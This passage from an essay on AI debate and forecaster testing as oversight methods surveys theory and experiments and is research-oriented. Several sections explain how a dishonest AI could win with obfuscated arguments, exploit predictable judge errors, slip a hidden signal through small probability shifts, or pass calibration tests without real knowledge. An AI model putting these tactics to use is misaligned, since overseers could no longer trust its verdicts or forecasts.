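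This version also works when a single error changes the outcome, as with one bad clause in a contract. The random sampling in *How to Avoid Debate* would probably miss the clause, but in a debate the challenger points to it. The essay's example is Robert Moses, who drafted New York state laws containing a few phrases that gave him great power. The legislators who voted for the laws didn't notice the phrases, but a rival drafter of equal skill could have pointed them out.

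People often disagree about questions of judgment, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version of debate in which the proposer predicts how many people would give each answer. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, which is much like a review of studies on benefits and employment. Suppose the proposer leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the challenger disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

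The two AIs also produce every random number jointly, so neither can control it. This helps with a problem that Irving and colleagues left open. In a simulated ten-year forecast, a dishonest AI that controlled the random numbers could choose each year's chance events so that every year looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

In this version, if the predicted shares are all off by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may move by up to *K* points, and the number of human judgments the judge needs grows with *K*². That number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but even when *K* is 1, the published protocol has the judge collect millions of opinions about the disputed step. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce this. The protocol also guarantees only that the right side wins at least 60% of the time, so a legislature would need the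 majority verdict of about 65 debates to be 95% sure.

Doubly-efficient debate covers a much narrower class of questions than PSPACE. The AIs must be able to write out their reasoning in full, and a person with enough time must be able to check all of it. An AI that has learned to predict employment from vast amounts of data may need only a few steps, none of which a person could judge. The essay suggests that a version of this reasoning that people could judge might be as long as the training data. The AIs could try to split only the disputed step into smaller ones. But then a dishonest AI can use an obfuscated argument, in which neither the opponent nor the judge can find the fatal error.

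### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by counting the bits (single zeros and ones) the judge must read to reach the right verdict. It calls the minimum number a question's debate query complexity.

Suppose a calculation consists of a trillion simple logical operations, each with two inputs. The proposer writes down the result of every operation, and the challenger names one that is wrong. Naming one operation in a trillion takes 40 bits. The judge reads those bits, the operation's stated result and its two inputs, for a total of 43 bits. In general, the number of bits the judge reads is the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations, plus three.

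The same trick shortens debates that would otherwise leave the judge a lot to work out. The proposer writes down the judge's own reasoning about the debate, and the challenger looks for a mistake in it. The paper uses this to show that the judge can settle any question in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If a question is a million bits long and its answer depends on every bit, the judge must read at least around 20 bits. The paper gives this figure for any question of that length, however hard, but a hard question could take several times as many, which is still very little to read.

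The debaters in this theorem again have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so little reading. Judging can also take much longer than reading. A judge can read 43 bits in seconds, but if the disputed step is whether an old study applies to this country, an expert might need a week to decide.

### What the two AIs have to be like

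A rival can reduce the data a judge must collect as well as the amount it must read. In Goldwasser and colleagues' work, a verifier with one prover still had to collect a fair amount of its own data. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, 2025) studies a verifier with two competing provers, one of them honest. Suppose a budget office wants the more accurate of two models that predict which parents will stop working. With two such provers, it can get a model almost as accurate as the better one by checking what actually happened in a single family. With one prover, it would have to check almost every family to be equally precise.

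But the office would have to be sure that one of the provers was honest, without knowing which. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs equally capable AIs with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. Irving thinks an AI shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar AI that can see its reasoning, but that this fails if one of them is stronger or very different. Using two copies of one model avoids this mismatch, but a challenger with the same blind spots as the proposer won't attack them.

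Training could also go wrong. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both AIs become honest, get worse at spotting lies, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, says that the method still needs good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees about exploration, roughly that the AIs try enough strategies in training to find the good ones.

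Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many honest ways to win, and an AI can choose among them for its own purposes. It might defend a correct employment figure using only studies that make single mothers look workshy. Holland and colleagues analysed the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the proposer states probabilities. Because the judge tolerates small errors, the proposer can alter each number slightly without losing, and the amount of information it passes on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for errors in the same direction over several rounds reduces the problem, but makes more work for the judge.

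### Whether the theorems describe the right ability

The PSPACE theorem assumes that AI has far more computing power than people have. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is probably the wrong way to model AI's superiority. Every physical computer faces much the same limits, so even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. The paper's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that seems to solve one of these hard problems, probably because it has learned which cases nature produces. An AI adviser that was unusually good at predicting how parents respond to an allowance would most likely have learned this from data too.

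The objection is strongest against the 2018 theorem, since doubly-efficient debate doesn't need AIs with impossible amounts of computing power. But doubly-efficient debate also assumes the AIs already know how people would judge each step. There may be a winning argument that the AIs have no way to learn.

Lechner and colleagues therefore study debate as a learning problem. The AIs face a series of questions. For each one, they propose an answer, argue about it and hear the judge's verdict, but nobody tells them the correct answer. They don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. The paper counts a mistake each time the proposed answer is false. For AIs that cooperate, it defines a quantity called the debate learning dimension and proves that this equals the number of mistakes that the best learner that doesn't use randomness makes in the worst case.

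Rivalry is not always the best way to learn. In one constructed example, cooperating AIs make at most one mistake, while opposed AIs can be wrong in half of all rounds. The usual way of scoring the challenger is also flawed, because it counts every debate the challenger loses, even though no challenger can beat a true answer that the proposer defends perfectly. In the worst case, every challenger loses every round, so one that raises only useless objections scores as well as any other. In another example, two AIs that are both optimal by this score have a one in four chance of being wrong in every round, forever. If the score counts only the debates that the challenger could have won, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

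These examples are artificial, and they don't show that cooperation would work better for questions about tax or benefits. The results on unreliable judges are more worrying. When an AI learns from ordinary labelled examples, *k* wrong labels need not cause many more than *k* extra mistakes. In debate, there are cases where the AIs would make only *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. This could affect even a legislature that never holds a debate itself, because debate in the 2018 proposal is mainly a training method. The finished AI can simply give its answer, and the legislature would be relying on verdicts that other people gave during training.

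## Why a false argument may defeat both the opponent and the judge

Debate protects the judge only if the honest AI can point to a mistake. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest AI always can, because both AIs know how a person would judge every written step. But when an argument rests on claims that neither AI can settle, a dishonest AI may win with an argument that its opponent knows is wrong. Irving and others had foreseen this possibility, and it occurred in 2020 when people debated physics problems.

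### Debates between people

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a test of debate with people in every role. The debaters argued about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string before judges who knew less physics than they did. The researchers recruited the first judges online, and many of them paid little attention or reasoned poorly. Later judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, which made it unlikely that they could solve the debate problems themselves.

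Debaters defending wrong answers found several ways to cheat, such as steering the conversation away from the weak part of their argument, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. The new rules required both sides to list their claims and objections. One disputed claim then went to the next round, and whoever won the last round won the whole debate.

Other debaters made an ambiguous statement and chose its meaning later. Suppose an AI says that the child allowance has "little effect on work". If the challenger shows that mothers would cut their hours, the AI can say it meant the number of people with jobs. If the challenger disputes the effect on jobs instead, the AI can say it meant hours. Cross-examination remedies this by saving a copy of the AI when it makes the statement, so that the challenger can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy has no information about which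 part of the argument the challenger is attacking, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. When the debater is a person, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer instead.

A debater could also mislead the judge using only true claims. The debate followed up on one claim at a time, so the honest debater could not object to the impression the claims gave together. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given everything both sides had just said. The honest debater could then direct the debate to that question and explain why the true claims didn't support the conclusion.

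The researchers changed the scoring so that it would not reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the debater closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater beats an honest one 98% of the time. The researchers instead used a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confidence in a false claim. Over a hundred such claims, the overconfident debater would gain about 2 points on the 98 true ones and lose about 11 on the two false ones, compared with an honest debater.

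An obfuscated argument contains a few bad steps that ruin it, among so many good ones that random checks would probably miss them. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are bad. Researchers studying debate found that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments, and they found no fix.

### The factoring example

Suppose a dishonest AI claims that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime. A number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90, so the AI only has to argue that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 89. It splits this into three claims: there is no factor from 2 to 29, none from 30 to 59, and none from 60 to 89. The last claim is false because 83 is a factor. The honest AI can discover this with at most 88 divisions. It wins by asking the judge to divide 8,051 by 83.

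The honest AI can also show that 8,051 isn't prime without finding a factor. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime. A computer can find this remainder in about twenty multiplications by keeping only the remainder at each stage, but the result doesn't give the factors.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. A laptop can run a test of this kind on it in a moment, while trying every possible factor up to its square root would take about 10^308 divisions. Much faster factoring methods exist, but no published one is practical for an ordinary computer at this size.

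Suppose the dishonest AI claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It splits the possible factors into a lower and an upper half and says that neither contains an actual factor. The honest AI knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it guesses. The dishonest AI splits the chosen half again, and after about a thousand splits only one number is left. The judge divides RSA-2048 by that number and rules for the dishonest AI if there is a remainder. There almost certainly is one, because the honest AI would have had to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach a factor.

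Splitting worked in the debate about how many of 70 million children would be worse off because the challenger could calculate the true figure for each half of the list. In this debate, the challenger can't work out the true answer for each half. The dishonest AI doesn't know the factors either, but it can say "no factor here" every time without knowing them. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but in this debate lying is far easier.

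### Why "it is wrong somewhere" doesn't win

The honest AI could say, "I don't know which half is wrong, but one must be, because my own proof is right." But the dishonest AI can say the same thing about the honest proof. Suppose the honest proof claims that a lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test for primes is reliable. The dishonest AI can reply that one of these claims must be wrong, though it can't say which. Any step of the honest proof the judge examines is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest argument.

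If the judge accepts the complaint that an argument has a hidden flaw, a dishonest challenger can use it to defeat any long, sound argument, and the procedure loses completeness. The procedure loses soundness if the judge ignores the complaint, because obfuscated arguments then succeed. The judge could tell sound arguments from obfuscated ones by checking every step, but debate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

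The rules let the honest AI describe its uncertainty precisely. It can give each half an even chance of containing the smaller factor and add that if the lower half doesn't contain it, the upper half certainly does. This accurately describes what the AI knows, but the judge still cannot tell whether it is true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring itself would defeat debate. The honest AI could explain that a mistake in a short proof about primes would be fairly easy to find, while a factor of RSA-2048 would not. The judge could then treat the failure to find a mistake as good evidence for the proof and very weak evidence for the dishonest argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests another defence, in which the honest AI multiplies two primes it chose and asks a fresh copy of its opponent whether the product has factors. The essay also gives problems for which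 nobody can feasibly write such test questions.

The physics debates were more worrying because the honest arguments were also long and tangled. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and less than half of the structure already contained around 30 claims. An error in any one of many claims could ruin the whole argument. At the lowest level, the widest gap between the two sides' estimates was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater on such a point, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

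### Building one on purpose

A dishonest AI can build such an argument for any false conclusion, F. It picks a statement, A, that seems about as likely to be true as false, then claims both that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. In formal logic, "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

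If the opponent challenges A, the AI picks another uncertain statement, B. It claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The AI can split "if A then F" in the same way. After twenty levels it has about a million claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

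The AI looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It repeats this many times, until it either ends up defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make its conclusion easy to support.

### A policy version

In the child allowance debate, the proposer said that parents' employment would fall by 0.5% and the challenger said 1.25%. Suppose the challenger is right, and knows this from patterns in the results of hundreds of earlier benefit reforms. The proposer responds with a detailed model, dividing working parents into 10,000 equal groups by traits such as region, occupation and age of children, and claims that employment would fall by 0.5% in every group. In fact, everyone in 75 of the groups would stop working, which adds the missing 0.75%, but neither AI can tell which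 groups these are.

If the challenger picks one group to dispute, it has a 99.25% chance of picking one where the proposer is right. The judge could investigate groups at random, but would need to check about 400 for a 95% chance of finding one where the proposer is wrong, and each investigation might take months. The challenger can truthfully say that the total doesn't match experience, but the proposer can reply that none of the earlier reforms was quite like this one.

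A proposer could also spread the error over so many steps that correcting any one of them would barely change the result. A model of employment involves hundreds of choices, such as which years of data to use and whether a parent on unpaid leave counts as employed. If each of 200 choices shrinks the estimated loss by just under half a percent of its size, together they reduce it from 1.25% to 0.5%. The challenger can find any of these choices, but successfully disputing one would only raise the estimate from 0.5% to about 0.502%. Its best reply would be that all the choices lean the same way. To judge that, the legislature would have to know what the neutral choice was in each case, and economists often disagree about this.

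This matters because, in Barnes and Christiano's view, experts can reasonably be 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Experts rely on concepts and instincts they acquired from many examples, and so would an AI that had learned to predict employment from vast amounts of data.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if AIs have realistic computing power, debate can solve at most the problems in a class called MA, far short of the PSPACE result. In MA, the prover gives the verifier one proof of manageable length, and the verifier checks it using some random choices. Debate could still save the judge a lot of reading, but it couldn't establish a conclusion whose full justification was too long for the AI to write. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no justification that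 is short enough to write out, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

### How common the problem may be

The physics experiments are limited evidence for this pessimism. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. But when a reader asked whether they had asked other experts to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had done so systematically. Other experts might have found some of the flaws.

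Comments under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* give some reasons for optimism. A debater making a false argument has to spread the error across many claims, which is easy with factoring but may be recognisably hard in other subjects. Weaker forms of the problem seem common, because an AI asked for the best plan often knows that a longer search would find a better one. But in most of those cases, an opponent with more computing time can find the better plan and win. Factoring is unusual because a search that falls just short of finding a factor gives the judge nothing. Part of a policy argument is like the search for a better plan, since a challenger with more time could often find a cheaper way to reach the same children, but finding the missing 75 groups is more like finding a factor.

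In an online comment, Irving says that scalable oversight experiments since the original debate paper were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and hopes for more tests with people and for datasets designed to elicit such arguments. Not finding obfuscated arguments in an ordinary debate experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a capable AI couldn't make them.

### When judges make predictable mistakes

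Even if the honest AI finds the error, the judge may not recognise it. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning by exploiting a judge's mistakes. Training that rewards winning can teach an AI to do this even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Debate is particularly vulnerable here because the challenger can choose which step to dispute. An honest challenger can use that choice to pick out one bad clause in a long contract, but a dishonest one can use it to search a sound argument for a true step that people would reject. If an honest analysis has 1,000 steps and people reliably misjudge 1% of them, the dishonest challenger has about ten to choose from, and a longer analysis would give it more. A judge who is right about 99% of steps could therefore decide nearly every debate wrongly if the challenger knew which steps to attack.

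One such step might be the claim that the share of mothers in work rose in every region but fell in the country as a whole. This can happen if many families move to regions where fewer mothers work, but it sounds impossible. The proposer could defend this step with a small table of numbers, but would find it harder to correct a judge who had a mistaken idea of how single mothers respond to money.

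Adding more judges doesn't correct errors that they share. If 60% of people would make the same mistake about a step, a panel of 101 people chosen at random has about a 98% chance of reaching the wrong majority verdict, compared with 60% for one person.

A reader of *Debate update* made the related objection that polarised political disputes usually come from conflicting worldviews. Each worldview is nearly self-consistent, so each of a person's wrong beliefs makes the others harder to correct. Someone who believes that benefits make people idle may also distrust the studies that say otherwise and the academics who wrote them. Breaking an argument into smaller steps helps much less if the judge brings the same assumptions to every step.

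Good performance on ordinary questions also doesn't guarantee good performance in a debate. People who answered every physics question with Newton's laws would do well on questions about bridges but badly on questions about the clocks in navigation satellites, which need corrections from Einstein's theories. An AI defending a false claim would choose questions like those about satellites if it could. Researchers have suggested looking for forms of debate that report uncertainty when the questions become too different from those people usually answer correctly. That would prevent some false verdicts, but a legislature might get the answer "uncertain" most often on the unfamiliar policies for which it most wanted advice.

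### Misleading with the truth

The question that Barnes and Christiano added to each round protects the judge only from misleading impressions about the matter under debate. The honest but selective arguments that Holland and colleagues study can still mislead the judge about other matters. In one of their examples, an AI proves that a bridge is unsafe and chooses its evidence to suggest that poor maintenance was to blame. The challenger has no reason to object, because the judge asked only whether the bridge was safe.

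Holland and colleagues formally analyze how far a proposer can bias the probabilities it states without losing. Suppose the proposer raises every probability by Δ if the answer to a yes-or-no side question is yes, and lowers it by Δ if the answer is no. Let *K* be the number of points by which one-point errors in the steps can move the final probability, and let *d* be 150*K*. The researchers prove that if Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), the proposer's chance of winning against an honest challenger stays within 1.4 percentage points of the true probability of a "yes" on the main question.

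The debate also reveals information about the side question. Over *T* rounds, the amount is at least proportional to *h* × min(1, Δ²*T*), where *h* measures how uncertain the answer was at the start. The proof assumes that every step's probability lies between 1% and 99%, since a nearly certain step leaves little room for adjustment. When *K* is 1, the proposer can shift each probability by up to about 0.04 percentage points. Ignoring constants, revealing most of the answer would take about six million rounds. An analysis of thousands of pages could take that many rounds, because each round covers only one bit.

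Holland and colleagues also calculate how well their remedy works if the challenger averages the errors over *W* rounds. An honest proposer defending a true claim would still win at least 60% of the time, while a proposer with a bias of at least 1/(*d*√*W*) would win less than 1% of the time. For the bias of 0.04 points, averaging over 256 rounds would be enough, but the judge would have to collect human opinions on all 256 instead of one.

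The theorems are worrying because they show that the rules leave the proposer free to send a hidden signal. They don't show that the judge reaches a wrong verdict or forms a false belief. In the mathematical model, the signal is accurate, since the proposer shifts its numbers according to the true answer to the side question.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving had by then left the UK AI Security Institute to become chief scientist of the organisation Resolution. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and used the height of their hands to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve "superalignment", the alignment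 of superintelligent AI. Irving indicated strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight at length.

Another alignment researcher has posed a dilemma for debate that they consider close to Yudkowsky's objection. If the AIs really plan how to win, they will think of ways to do so outside the rules, such as hacking the judge or the opposing AI. If they don't, they won't be capable enough to make a decisive difference. The researcher later called this a false dichotomy, and for policy analysis it does seem too strong. An AI could be much better than a budget office at estimating the effects of a benefit and still be unable to break out of a well-guarded computer. But the objection identifies an assumption behind every theorem about debate, which is that the AIs can affect the verdict only through the messages they send.

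Irving thinks an honest AI can win a debate even if obfuscated arguments exist, as long as its argument meets certain conditions. Two of these conditions are that small errors don't overturn the conclusion and that the AI making the argument knows how to answer the claims it relies on. A proposer that didn't know which of its 10,000 groups would stop working would fail the second condition. Irving's approach would help a legislature only if someone could tell that the condition had failed.

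## Why some would judge the forecaster's record instead of the argument

Patients rarely follow their doctor's reasoning, but they can find out whether earlier patients recovered. A legislature could likewise judge an AI adviser by its past predictions instead of searching its argument for errors that neither side of a debate can find.

### A novice facing two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice might have five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

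The arguments are hard for a novice to use because they rest largely on claims that only experts can assess, such as that a study of single mothers controlled for the right factors. The novice can seldom judge how well those claims support the conclusion, either. But the novice can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which suggests that the first knows more. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence and warns that quick, smooth replies may only show good coaching.

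Counting how many experts agree can also mislead. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's followers agree either way, so a thousand of them add nothing. By the same reasoning, a legislature would learn little more from ten copies of one AI that all gave the same answer than from one copy. Experts' interests are easier to check and can matter a great deal. In one comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors.

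Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A statement that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject, and the novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. The evidence is strongest when a lucky guess is unlikely, as when a doctor picks, from tens of thousands of medicines, the one that works.

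Novices often can't get the records, as Goldman concedes. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. But experts with proven records can vouch for others, including the people they trained. Extending trust this way looks less safe for AI, because a company may replace its model several times before a ten-year forecast can be checked, and an old model's record is only weak evidence about a new one trained differently.

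In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) replies that novices need expertise to apply any of the five criteria to a serious dispute. If new brake pads work well, a novice can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Experts still disagree about whether COVID lockdowns did more good than harm. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, but other research finds that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If experts can't agree on whether past predictions were accurate, novices have little hope of working it out.

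Levy argues that people use these criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions and carefully checks which experts those institutions endorse will end up trusting the wrong experts. Advice to novices therefore does little good, and effort should go into institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise.

This objection is strong for claims about what a policy caused, but weaker when everyone has agreed beforehand on the question, the deadline and the source of the answer. If two AIs predict whether the official unemployment rate will be above 5% next December, a novice has to trust the statistics office but doesn't have to understand unemployment. A public body that scored such forecasts would also be the kind of institution Levy wants.

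### Keeping score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

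Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions. Four of the first five events happen, and one of the last five.

| Forecaster | First five questions | Last five questions | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% each | 50% each | Yes | 0.25 |
| B | 80% each | 20% each | Yes | 0.16 |
| C | 100% each | 0% each | No | 0.20 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but almost useless, because A can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. Forecaster C is badly overconfident but still beats A. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell events apart, and gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a 70% chance and a forecaster says 50%, the expected score gets worse by the square of the error, or 0.04.

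A score means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. If every event were a coin toss, an expert who knew this would still score 0.25. Scoring two forecasters on the same questions avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of questions to tell them apart.

Suppose one forecaster's long-run score is better than another's by 0.02. The worse forecaster can easily score better on a single question by luck. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question, the standard error of the average difference over *n* independent questions is 0.15/√*n*. An 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires the gap to be about 2.8 times this standard error. So √*n* must be about 2.8 × 0.15/0.02 = 21, which means the comparison needs about 440 questions. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would take nearly 1,800.

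A budget office that published ten checkable forecasts a year would take 44 years to reach 440. An AI could answer that many in an afternoon, but the legislature would still have to wait for the outcomes. Related questions also provide less evidence. If fifty of them depend on whether there is a recession, the legislature may learn little more from them than from one question.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

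The arithmetic above assumes that forecasters try to be accurate, but a forecaster may only want to pass the test. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the events can still be calibrated, whatever happens.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) illustrates the idea with a weaker test that compares only the average forecast with how often the event happened. Suppose a forecaster who knows no economics gives the probability each month that unemployment will rise, starting with 50%. Each later forecast is 100% if the sum of the forecasts so far is below the number of months in which unemployment rose, and 0% if it is above. The two totals always differ by exactly one half, so after 100 months the average forecast is half a percentage point from the true frequency, whatever unemployment did.

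The full calibration test is harder to pass because it checks each stated probability separately. A predictable forecaster could fail it badly if the event happened every time the forecast was below 50% and never happened otherwise. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by choosing its forecasts partly at random, so no one can arrange a sequence of outcomes to make it fail.

Luciano Pomatto's *Testable Forecasts* (2019) shows that a benchmark doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agency passes any forecaster who gives the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than the agency's own statistical model does. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sequences of answers. An ignorant forecaster can pick one at random, give it zero probability, and raise the model's probabilities for all the others in proportion. The forecaster then passes unless the chosen sequence occurs,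 so the chance of passing is at least 99.9%. The agency could demand a large winning margin, but it would then reject true experts whenever its own model was right.

### Why so many tests fail

Sandroni showed in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can pass other tests besides calibration. Olszewski and Sandroni later extended this result to any test that uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as desired, however much data the tester collects.

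The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature:

1. Nature chooses the sequence of outcomes. The forecaster chooses a theory, which gives a probability for the next event after every possible history. The forecaster wins if the test never rejects the theory. Both can choose at random.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the probabilities with which Nature chooses. Announcing those probabilities as the theory would win at least 95% of the time, because the test rarely rejects the truth.
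3. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, says that a player who can do this well after learning the opponent's probabilities can do almost as well without learning them, by making the right random choice.
4. There is therefore a random way of choosing theories that wins almost 95% of the time against every possible sequence of outcomes, including the one that actually occurs.

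In rock-paper-scissors, likewise, a player who knows how often the opponent plays each move can at least break even on average, and so can a player who knows nothing about the opponent and plays each move a third of the time.

The minimax theorem doesn't hold for every infinite game. Olszewski and Sandroni make it apply by restricting the forecaster to a finite list of probabilities in each period, which they show puts the forecaster at almost no disadvantage. They prove that a winning strategy exists, but it might be very hard to compute. That would presumably be less of an obstacle for a superhuman AI than for a human charlatan.

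The result also depends on which forecasts the test uses. The tests it covers ignore a forecast such as "if unemployment rises in March, it will fall in April" when unemployment doesn't rise in March. Tests that also use forecasts about histories that never happened can catch an ignorant forecaster, and *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one that rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Human experts could hardly write down what they would predict after every possible history, but an agency with a frozen copy of an AI could ask it about as many invented histories as the agency liked. Nobody has turned the theoretical test into a practical one.

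A second condition is that the test must accept a true expert whatever the truth turns out to be. Pomatto considers a tester who can rule some possibilities out, for example by assuming that the future depends only on the present state of the economy. A good test then exists if an average of the remaining theories' predictions would be very different from the predictions of every single theory. The best test compares the expert's forecasts with this average. But strong assumptions can make the expert unnecessary. If the tester knew, for instance, that the events were independent and equally likely, they could learn the probability from past data. In Stewart (2009), *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, a tester who starts with beliefs about which theories are likely can usually tell informed experts from ignorant ones, but the test rejects informed experts in cases where the tester would soon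 have learned the true probabilities alone.

The forecaster must also know the test, or at least how likely the tester is to choose each of several tests, because no single strategy passes every test. But an agency that publishes its scoring rules, as a public body normally would, loses this protection.

These theorems describe a forecaster that sets out to beat a particular test, so they aren't evidence that most good records are fakes. If developers rewarded an AI for passing such a test, the AI could learn to do this without anyone intending it.

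### What a rival forecaster adds

Adding a second forecaster changes the result. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) studies a case in which one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities and the tester doesn't know which. For each forecaster, the paper's test multiplies together the probabilities they gave to what happened, then picks the forecaster with the higher product.

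Suppose each of ten events has an 80% chance and eight of them happen. The informed forecaster said 80% every time and the ignorant one said 50%. The product of the probabilities the informed forecaster gave to the actual outcomes is about seven times as large as the ignorant forecaster's. After 50 events, 40 of which happen, it is about 15,000 times as large. The test reaches any desired reliability within a fixed number of periods, whatever strategy the ignorant forecaster uses, with one exception. It may pick an ignorant forecaster whose predictions were nearly always close to the truth, but that mistake does little harm.

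The second step of the minimax argument fails once the forecaster is compared with the rival. Suppose Nature tosses a coin each month to decide whether the chance of a rise in unemployment is 90% or 10%. An ignorant forecaster who says 50% every month is right on average, and no fair test of that forecaster alone would fail them. But a rival who knows how the coin landed will say 90% or 10% and do far better.

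Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use disagreements differently, in a test they call cross-calibration. In the months when one forecaster gives a 40% chance of a rise in unemployment and the other gives 30%, unemployment can't rise both 40% and 30% of the time. If the same disagreement keeps recurring, at least one of them must fail. A true expert is certain to pass in the long run, while an ignorant one fails unless the true probabilities belong to a set that is, in a technical sense, very small. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, this one has no fixed deadline.

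If neither forecaster is informed, the likelihood test still picks a winner, but that winner is only the less bad of two guessers. Under a stricter form of cross-calibration, at least one of two ignorant forecasters will fail on all but a small set of outcomes, but true experts sometimes fail too. This test also requires the forecasters to make their random choices separately. If they can coordinate, as two copies of the same AI might easily do, they can act as one forecaster and both pass.

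An agency could also use money to deter ignorant forecasters, but with a single expert this works only slightly. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023), the expert receives a payment, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. A real expert who can investigate after signing will always accept this contract. A charlatan will refuse it under some beliefs about the outcome, but no contract of this kind makes a charlatan refuse under all beliefs.

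Barreras and Riascos (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, get a stronger result with two forecasters and just one event. Each forecaster's pay depends on how much better its Brier score is than its rival's, plus a small bonus. Suppose the agency pays a forecaster $10,000 for every 0.01 by which its score beats its rival's, charges it $10,000 for every 0.01 by which it falls short, and adds a bonus of $30,000. A forecaster who knows the true probability expects at least $30,000, since no other forecast has a better expected score. An ignorant forecaster thinks the true probability could be either 20% or 60%. Its safest forecast is 40%, but that would be 20 points off in either case, so it would expect to lose $40,000 to an informed rival. The bonus reduces the expected loss to $10,000, so the ignorant forecaster still turns the contract down.

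The bonus must be less than a quarter of the squared gap between the two plausible forecasts. The paper sets it at half the squared gap, which in this example would be $80,000. With a bonus that large, the forecaster who said 40% would expect to make money.

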